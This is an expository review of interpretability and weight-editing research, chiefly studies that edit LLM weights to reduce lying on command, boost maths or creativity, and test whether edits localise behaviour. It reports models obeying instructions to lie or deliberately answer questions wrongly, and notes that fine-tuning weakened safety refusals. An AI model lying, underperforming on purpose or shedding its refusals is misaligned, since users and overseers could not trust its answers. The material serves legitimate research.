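In the editing task, the agent had to raise BLEU on second-order equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. All three runs succeeded, raising BLEU on hidden equations by 24 to 32%. The edits made the model write formulas in the same notation as the reference answers, but they did not increase the share of correct solutions. Random edits of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect.

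Not all of the successful edits used weights with high activation-weighted scores. One run chose 64 neurons by the size of their gradients, and their median score was higher than the scores of 98% of the neurons in their layers. Another chose 85 neurons that together signalled when the model was about to write a curly bracket, and their median score was higher than the scores of only 55%. The remaining run edited no neurons, only 3,072 weights in the matrix that represents the vocabulary. Neurons with ordinary scores can work well if they are active at the right moments and the edit changes what they add to the output.

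### Learned components

All the methods so far choose among units that already exist in the model, such as weights, neurons and attention heads. Parameter decomposition learns new units by rewriting a weight matrix as a large set of simpler ones. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use components of the form $u_cv_c^{\top}$, each with a gate $g_{t,c}$ that turns it on or off at each token. Together they have to reproduce the layer's output:

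$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c .$$

The vector $v_c$ determines what the component responds to, and $u_c$ determines what it adds to the output. A single weight $W_{ij}$ is a special case in which $v_c$ picks out input channel $j$, $u_c$ has $W_{ij}$ as its only nonzero entry, and the gate is always on. Removing that component changes the output by exactly Wanda's score. In general, removing component $c$ changes the sum above by $\lVert u_c\rVert$ times the norm over tokens of $g_{t,c}(v_c\cdot x_t)$. This product is an activation-weighted score for a learned unit.

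To make the components interpretable, Cao and colleagues tie each one to a feature of the model's activations. Ideally, they would remove each component in turn and measure its effect on every feature, but with 36,864 of each, there are about 1.4 billion pairs. They instead train one sparse code that both represents the features and controls the gates, so the components and features match from the start.

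The tests covered one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. A language model judge was given four texts that activated one component and one that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. On Gemma-2-2B, it was right 62% of the time for the method's components and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for those from VPD, an earlier decomposition method. The method's components also overlapped far less than VPD's in the tokens that activated them (a Jaccard index of 0.03 against 0.44).

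Cao and colleagues also test the components with localised weight edits, and describe the components as causally editable. An editor could in principle remove a component that handles one kind of information, even if it is spread over thousands of weights with low individual scores. However, each decomposition covers only one matrix and requires training on 2 billion tokens, whereas Wanda scores a whole model with about half a million.

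### What each method needs

| Method | Forward passes | Gradients | Labels | Training | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | No | No | No | No | Size of the weight alone |
| Activation-weighted | Yes | No | No, but editing needs target and reference text | No | Change in a layer's output after deleting a weight or neuron |
| SNIP and Weight-Adjusted Gradients | Yes | Yes | Text or answers to predict | No | Change in the loss, assuming a straight-line response |
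| Relevance propagation | Yes | A backward pass of relevance | No, but editing needs examples of the behaviour | No | Share of the model's output that passes through a weight or neuron |
| Steer2Edit | Yes, including generating answers | No | Answers sorted by attribute | No | How well a component's average output lines up with a steering vector |
| SWEET | Yes, including generating answers | No | Correct answers, to find suitable problem pairs | No | Average contribution of a component along a chosen direction |
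| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Yes, during training | No | Yes, for each matrix | When a learned component is active and what it adds |

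## Does a successful edit show that the chosen weights encode the behaviour?

A successful edit shows that changing the chosen weights changes the behaviour. People often go further and say that the weights "encode" the behaviour, which can mean any of four things:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The weights are active during the behaviour | Measuring their input channels on target and reference data |
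| The behaviour depends on them | Deleting them, and comparing the result with deleting other weights of similar size |
| They serve only that behaviour | Deleting them, and looking for changes in what else the model does |
| They store the behaviour | Deleting them, and checking whether the behaviour can still come back |

An activation-weighted score measures only activity. Testing whether the chosen weights encode a behaviour requires experiments on edited models, and even then one result can have several explanations. For example, a model that no longer lies when ordered to lie may reply honestly because it has lost the ability to produce false answers, the tendency to obey such orders, or the ability to recognise them.

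### The case for localisation

The maths experiments are the best evidence that a small set of weights can matter much more for one ability than for others. Deleting the selected weights removed most of the models' maths ability and harmed other abilities about as much as random deletions did. Christ and colleagues got the same pattern in all five models when they used MATH problems instead of GSM8K to choose the weights, with the same settings, so the result doesn't depend on one dataset or on tuning the method to it.

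The comparison with random deletion could be stricter, though. In Llama 3.2 1B, every selected weight ranked in the top 15% of its layer on maths problems, so it usually contributed more to the layer's output than a random weight would. The comparison rules out the number of deleted weights as the explanation, but maths could still be more fragile than the other abilities. A stronger test would also delete weights that rank high on reading but not on maths. If reading then collapsed and maths survived, fragility could not explain both results.

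MuTual, one of the five language and common-sense tests used to look for side effects, is also uninformative, because scores on it never fell, even when the deletions ruined the model's other abilities. Christ and colleagues suggest that the models were guessing on it all along.

The honesty edit passed a more demanding test. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 100 new questions, each with three new wordings of an order to lie. The unedited model made clear false claims 68.4% of the time and the edited model 8.3%. When they instead deleted random weights of similar size, the rate was 66.5%. The edit raised perplexity by only 1%, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop in false claims.

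The edit might also delete weights the model needs for all text, like the super weights described earlier. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues checked this in five models by looking for channels whose strength on truthful prompts was already in the top 1% of their layer. None of the weights with positive scores took their input from such a channel. The threshold on the ratio of the two norms seems to keep these channels out.

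### Random and placebo masks

The team also built masks that should have no effect if orders to state falsehoods are what matters. They made a placebo mask from truthful requests in varied wordings, and a random mask from weights in the same size ranges. They compared these with masks from three kinds of order: to lie, to answer wrongly in a fictional setting, and to answer wrongly as if by mistake. They then deleted the selected weights and measured lying on prompts that they had not used to build the masks. The table gives the change in percentage points:

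| Model | Fiction | Mistake | Lie | Random | Truthful paraphrase | Lying rate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −51.9 | −39.6 | −26.7 | −1.1 | −1.8 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −28.8 | −27.9 | −24.2 | +0.3 | −2.5 | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | −11.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 | +0.7 | +4.7 | 34.4% |
| Falcon3-3B | −14.4 | −16.0 | −8.2 | −2.3 | −1.6 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.3 | −4.9 | −4.2 | +4.0 | +1.8 | 8.5% |
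| Average | −22.2 | −18.3 | −13.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | |

On average, the control masks had no effect on lying, while the other masks clearly reduced it. But the controls did affect some individual models. On Gemma-3-4B, the placebo mask raised lying by slightly more than the lie mask lowered it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the random mask had nearly as large an effect as the lie mask, in the opposite direction. The evidence is therefore strong for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker for the smallest model.

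In one large model, OLMo-2-32B, deleting random weights raised honest replies on LIARS' BENCH from 27.5% to 37.8%, about a quarter of the gain from the real edit. Some of an edit's success may therefore come simply from disturbing the model, though most of the gain here depended on which weights the team chose.

The random weights don't exactly match the selected weights in size. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues sorted each layer's weights into ten groups by size and drew as many from each group as the real mask contained, but the median random weight was still about 2.3 times as large as the median selected weight. They differ because most of the selected weights are filler, near-zero weights that the rule adds to reach its 4% quota. Their median size is about 4% of the median for all weights. If weights follow a normal distribution, random draws from the smallest tenth have a median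 of about 9% of the overall median, which would account for the factor of 2.3. The mismatch makes the random deletion slightly harsher than the real one, so it doesn't weaken the comparison.

The arrangement of the deleted weights is a more important difference. Deleting the weights with positive scores silences entire input channels, whereas random deletion removes scattered weights from many channels without silencing any. Deleting whole channels at random, or channels that respond to a harmless instruction, would be a closer control.

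### Why overlap between masks misleads

The placebo mask shares 91% of its weights with the lie mask but has none of the lie mask's effect on lying. This can happen because the informative weights, those with positive scores, make up at most a fifth of each mask. The rest are filler, selected mainly because they are tiny, which they are whichever prompts the team uses.

Suppose 9% of the weights in each mask are informative and the other 91% are filler. Two masks with the same filler would overlap by 91% even if they had no informative weights in common.

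To check that the informative weights did the work, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues edited the two parts of the mask separately. These are the percentages of honest replies on LIARS' BENCH:

| Model | Unedited | Full mask | Informative weights only | Filler only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 39.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.8 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 68.3 |
| Falcon3-3B | 80.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 80.9 |
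| OLMo-2-1B | 50.4 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| Average | 63.9 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 65.1 |

Editing the informative weights alone works about as well as editing the full mask, and editing the filler alone barely changes the model. OLMo-2-1B is a possible exception because the filler gave about half of the gain, but differences of this size are within the noise for that model. The team also tested the informative weights at two stronger settings than the full mask, because there were so few of them. On AI Liar, the informative weights did slightly worse than the full mask (77.1% against 79.3%), and the filler alone gave 55.4%.

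The percentage of shared weights is therefore a poor measure of whether two masks do the same thing. A low overlap can mislead too, as the edits built from seven prompt formats show. Here are the overlaps the team reported:

| Masks compared | Shared share of the full masks | Shared share of the informative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lie orders and truthful paraphrases | 91% | not given |
| Different prompt formats | 70–92% | 18–65% |
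| Two separate sets of 25 prompts | not given | 49–58% |

Edits from different formats often shared few informative weights but produced similar honesty on single-turn tests. The overlap between two masks correlated only weakly with how well an edit transferred, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.43 depending on the model. Transfer varied little, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. Still, the similar results show that a mask can successfully change a behaviour without being the only one that does.

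### Would another sample select the same weights?

If a method finds weights that encode maths, it should find roughly the same weights when given different maths problems. Christ and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by drawing two random subsets of the maths and reference data and comparing the weights selected with each. With 100 or more samples, about 95% or more of the selected weights overlapped.

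Weight sizes alone can't explain this agreement, even though they are the same in both runs. If every channel had the same activation norm on all text, the top maths weights and the top reading weights would both be the largest weights, and the set difference would be empty.

A combination of size and chance could produce a selection, however. Suppose maths and reading text had identical true norms, and the measured norms differed only through random sampling. Set difference would then select weights near the cutoff that happened to score above it on maths and below it on reading. For a weight whose true score is $d$ units of noise above the cutoff, the chance of selection is

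$$p(d) = \Phi(d)\,[1-\Phi(d)],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of selecting the weight in both of two independent runs is $p(d)^2$. If weights are evenly spread around the cutoff, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{\int p(d)^2\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int p(d)\,\mathrm{d}d} \approx \frac{0.099}{0.564} \approx 18\%.$$

The noise in real data is more complicated, but 95% is far above 18%, so the selections must reflect a stable difference between the channel norms on the two datasets.

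That difference need not be about mathematical reasoning, because the two datasets also differ in features such as layout and length, which recur in every sample. With enough samples, any two datasets that differ consistently should give a reproducible selection. The 95% figure is good evidence that the measurement is precise, but it doesn't show what the weights do.

The honesty masks were less reproducible. Masks from two separate sets of 25 prompts shared about half of their informative weights. This isn't directly comparable with the maths figure because the studies used different selection rules and numbers of samples.

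The resulting edits still had similar effects. On Llama's validation data, edits from three random sets of 25 prompts gave 84.1%, 90.0% and 88.2% honest replies, and an edit from 400 prompts gave 90.4%. The edit from the team's hand-written set did best, at 93.4%, but the team had chosen that set using the same validation data.

Masks that share half their weights probably give similar results for one of two reasons. The shared weights may cause most of the effect, or many different selections from a larger pool of useful weights may be good enough. Editing only the shared weights, and then only those unique to each mask, would help distinguish these explanations.

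### Where the weights are and where the edit works

Christ and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of maths weights in every block of Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that the model spreads maths reasoning throughout its weights instead of concentrating it in a few layers. But their method partly guarantees this result. It selects the same top percentage of weights from each layer, then removes those that also rank high on reference data, so only the removal step can make the layers' shares differ. The even spread is therefore weak evidence that maths depends equally on every layer.

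A better test is to edit only some of the layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did this with the honesty edit, starting from either end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which have 28 to 32 layers, editing the first 13 to 16 gave 95% of the full gain. Starting from the last layer, they had to edit 19 to 31 layers to get the same result.

Editing some single layers also had a large effect. On Llama, editing only layer 13 gave 46% of the full edit's gain on LIARS' BENCH and 51% on AI Liar. Editing the last layers can reduce the gain. On Phi, leaving the last six layers unedited gave 123% of the full edit's gain on LIARS' BENCH.

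The layers with the most informative weights were not always the ones where editing had the most effect. They matched fairly well on Llama and Phi. On Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-3B, the informative weights were spread through the model or somewhat more concentrated in later layers, but most of the effect still came from editing the first half. The team reports the same for OLMo, although the full edit improved that model's score on LIARS' BENCH by only 2.1 points, too little to say much about where the gain came from.

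An early edit has an advantage because it changes the input to every later layer. If early layers determine whether the model follows an order, a later edit has to undo a result that other layers have already used. An edit's effect therefore depends partly on the computation that comes after the edited weight, which the weight's score doesn't measure.

Schapiro and colleagues found the opposite pattern for divergent thinking. On average, editing the last half of the layers was enough to get the full effect on the word-naming task. When they started from the first layer, they had to edit 78% of the layers to get 95% of the effect. The share needed when starting from the last layer ranged from 29% in Qwen-7B to 81% in Llama-8B.

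These figures contain some noise. On Qwen-14B, the edit that started from the front and included all 48 layers recovered only 94% of the effect. This is the same as the full edit, so the missing 6% must come from variation between samples of answers.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the tasks. Obeying an order to lie is a decision about content, which the model may make while reading the prompt, whereas divergent thinking affects which of many acceptable words comes next. This is plausible, but the methods also differed. The honesty study suppressed weights chosen by graded contrast, while the creativity study amplified weights chosen by set difference. Repeating the layer test for honesty with set difference would help separate the effect of the task from that of the selection rule. The honesty team found that set difference selected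 weights almost evenly across depth, so the positions of those weights alone don't explain the late-layer effect on creativity.

#### Reading the order or writing the answer

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also asked whether the important weights act while the model reads the instruction to lie or while it writes the false answer. To test this, they built masks from answers instead of prompts, taking activation norms only from the answer tokens. They used two sets of text with the same instruction to lie, one followed by false answers and the other by true ones.

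If the edit worked mainly by suppressing false answers as the model writes them, these masks should have worked well. On Llama, they gave about 22% of the usual gain on LIARS' BENCH and 35% on AI Liar. On Phi, they had almost no effect on LIARS' BENCH, and on Falcon they made the model less honest on both tests.

The team concludes that the weights matter while the model reads the order. However, the experiment compares weights chosen from prompts with weights chosen from answers, and both edits stay in place while the model reads and answers. A more direct test would apply the edit while the model reads the prompt and restore the original weights before it answers.

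Another measurement shows that the edited model keeps disfavouring a lie even after the lie has started. The team compared the edited and unedited models' next-token probabilities at each point in the unedited model's answers. On lies told by Llama, the difference was 2.2 nats (a unit for how far apart two probability distributions are) at the first token and still 1.9 at tokens 4 to 24. On honest answers, it largely disappeared after the first token.

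### Do the weights serve only one behaviour?

The placebo experiment suggests that "lying" is the wrong name for what the honesty edit removes. On all five models, masks from fictional orders worked better than masks from direct orders to lie, though the difference was only 0.1 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Masks from orders to make a mistake also worked better than those from direct orders to lie on four of the five. The idea of deceiving someone can't be essential to the contrast, since the prompts without it worked at least as well on average.

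Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore interpret the weights as responding to orders to state a falsehood. The fictional prompts may also have an advantage unrelated to meaning, since their wording is usually more elaborate and could push more channels past the threshold. They still include an explicit order to answer incorrectly, so the experiment doesn't show that a fictional setting alone is enough.

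The edit also affects orders that have little to do with deceiving a user. In one test, the system prompt told models to get multiple-choice questions wrong, using questions that they could answer when asked normally. The share of correct answers rose after the honesty edit:

| Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0% | 67.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.8% | 60.4% |
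| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 87.2% |

The sexism edit gives stronger evidence of shared mechanisms, because it made Llama more honest even though none of its prompts mentioned lying. Its gain was about 70% as large as the honesty edit's on LIARS' BENCH and about 79% as large on AI Liar, where honest replies rose from 27.8% to 76.3%. Most of the honesty edit's gain on this model can therefore be achieved without any examples of lying.

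Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that both edits weaken a mechanism for following orders to produce content that the model would not otherwise produce. The edits would then still have localised a behaviour, but a broader one than either edit targeted. The mechanism is probably narrower than instruction following in general, because the honesty edit lowered scores on ordinary format instructions much less than it lowered obedience to orders to lie.

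#### Creativity and factual knowledge

The attempt, described earlier, to protect factual knowledge during creativity edits tests more directly whether weights serve only one behaviour. When Schapiro and colleagues left the top-ranked MMLU weights unedited, MMLU accuracy didn't recover, while creativity scores rose by another 1.33 human percentile points, so editing those weights was evidently not necessary for the gain in creativity. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are functionally entangled in the models' weights.

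Many researchers would expect some weights to contribute to several unrelated abilities. Neural networks seem able to represent more features than they have neurons because features can share neurons, which is known as superposition. Changing a weight for one purpose may therefore harm other abilities.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out better selection. Suppose an input channel is equally active on creative and factual prompts and feeds two outputs, one used only for creative writing and the other only for factual recall. The weights to these outputs would be perfectly separable by function. But if they had the same magnitude, their activation-weighted scores would be identical on any text, and set difference would select both or neither. A method that accounts for what each output does could distinguish them.

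The maths and creativity results are also hard to compare because the edits differed in strength. Christ and colleagues amplified maths weights without a meaningful loss of general knowledge, but multiplied the weights by at most 1.1. Schapiro and colleagues allowed much stronger amplification and chose the strength by its effect on creativity. Maths may be easier to separate from other abilities, or a gentler edit may just do less damage.

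### Can the behaviour come back?

If the deleted weights stored a behaviour, the edited model should no longer show it, however it is elicited. The honesty edit fails this test, since edited Llama still complied with 68% of legitimate requests for false statements. On Phi and Falcon, edited models were slightly less honest than unedited ones in conversations that already contained an answer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compare this to earlier work on toxicity, which found that training had bypassed a model's toxic capability without removing it.

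They also built separate "recovery" masks from conversations in which a model had already lied and then either stood by the lie or corrected it. On Phi, the recovery mask raised honesty in such conversations from 57.5% to 73.1%, while the main edit lowered it to 47.9%. The recovery mask had almost no effect on LIARS' BENCH. On this model, obeying an initial instruction to lie and standing by an earlier lie seem to depend on different weights. This may not be true of other models, because the recovery mask made little difference to conversations on Llama or Falcon.

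A useful test for maths would be to retrain an edited model briefly, keeping the deleted weights at zero. If the model regained its maths ability after very little training, much of what it needs for maths probably survived in the remaining weights.

A deletion that has little effect is weak evidence that the deleted weights were irrelevant. If two parts of a model can do the same job, deleting either one may change nothing, although both are involved. Models can also compensate while they run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its contribution.

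The creativity edit shows a related overlap. Editing only the best single layer produced 50 to 72% of the full effect, depending on the model. Contributions this large can't add up across several layers, because their total would soon exceed the full effect. The result of editing one layer therefore isn't a fixed share of the behaviour that the layer contains, although this doesn't mean the layers are interchangeable.

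### Does finding the right place make editing easier?

If a behaviour has a location, editing there should work better than editing elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using causal tracing. This method corrupts a model's input, restores its internal activations at one place, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. A large recovery suggests that the restored activations carry the fact.

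The tracing results didn't predict which layer would be best to edit when replacing a fact with a new one. They were more closely related to success on other kinds of editing problem, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better. An edit can apparently override a fact by changing a layer where tracing suggests the fact isn't stored.

One reply is that tracing is used to find where information passes through the model, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the output. The mismatch therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of a fact's location, but not that facts have no location. The same caution applies to the honesty edit, since early changes can affect everything that comes after them.

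Another approach is to create a case with a known answer. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) inserted new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether several localization methods could find those weights. In a second test, they removed the neurons each method identified and measured how much of a memorised text the model forgot.

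The methods ranked in a consistent order on the two tests, and all of them showed some ability to localise the text. Methods adapted from pruning did well, which is encouraging for turning pruning scores into editing tools. But even the successful methods found neurons that mattered for a memorised text without being specific to it.

Later work on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, offers mixed evidence. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that the removal was harder to reverse when they trained the parts of the model that look up a fact than when they trained parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* Their controlled experiments suggested that no single set of parameters has to change for a model to forget something effectively.

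These findings can both be true. Some places may be better than others for a lasting edit, while several sets of weights are good enough. The honesty masks worked similarly despite sharing few informative weights, which is consistent with more than one set being good enough.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment* that freezing weights they had identified as safety-critical didn't stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals.

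### Is a single weight the right unit?

All of these tests assume that individual weights are sensible places to look for a behaviour. For many matrices, the value of an individual weight depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Let $Q$ be a rotation, which preserves lengths, and let $Q^{\top}$ be its inverse. A layer that receives the rotated vector $Qx$ and has weights $WQ^{\top}$ gives

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx,$$

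so its output is unchanged. In models with RMSNorm, it is possible to rotate the whole residual stream like this without changing what the model does, after absorbing the normalisation's channel-by-channel scaling into the next matrices. Yet the rotation changes almost every weight that reads from the stream, along with the activation norms. Two models with identical behaviour could therefore give different lists of important weights.

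The argument is weaker for the MLP's down matrix. Its inputs have passed through a nonlinear function one channel at a time, so an arbitrary rotation there would change what the model computes. These channels are therefore better candidates for meaningful units than arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. In the format study, down matrices contained 43 to 79% of the honesty edit's informative weights, and attention output matrices contained the rest.

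In the method of Cao and colleagues, described earlier, each learned component can combine many weights. They note that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does. Their method uses the model's activations to choose among them.

They also use the components to trace a known mechanism in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right person's name. In their account, some components detect a repeated name and pass information to others that stop the model from choosing it. They treat two components as connected if both tend to be active on the same text and the first writes in a direction that the second reads. An activation-weighted score for a single weight does not measure these connections, although a behaviour may depend on them.
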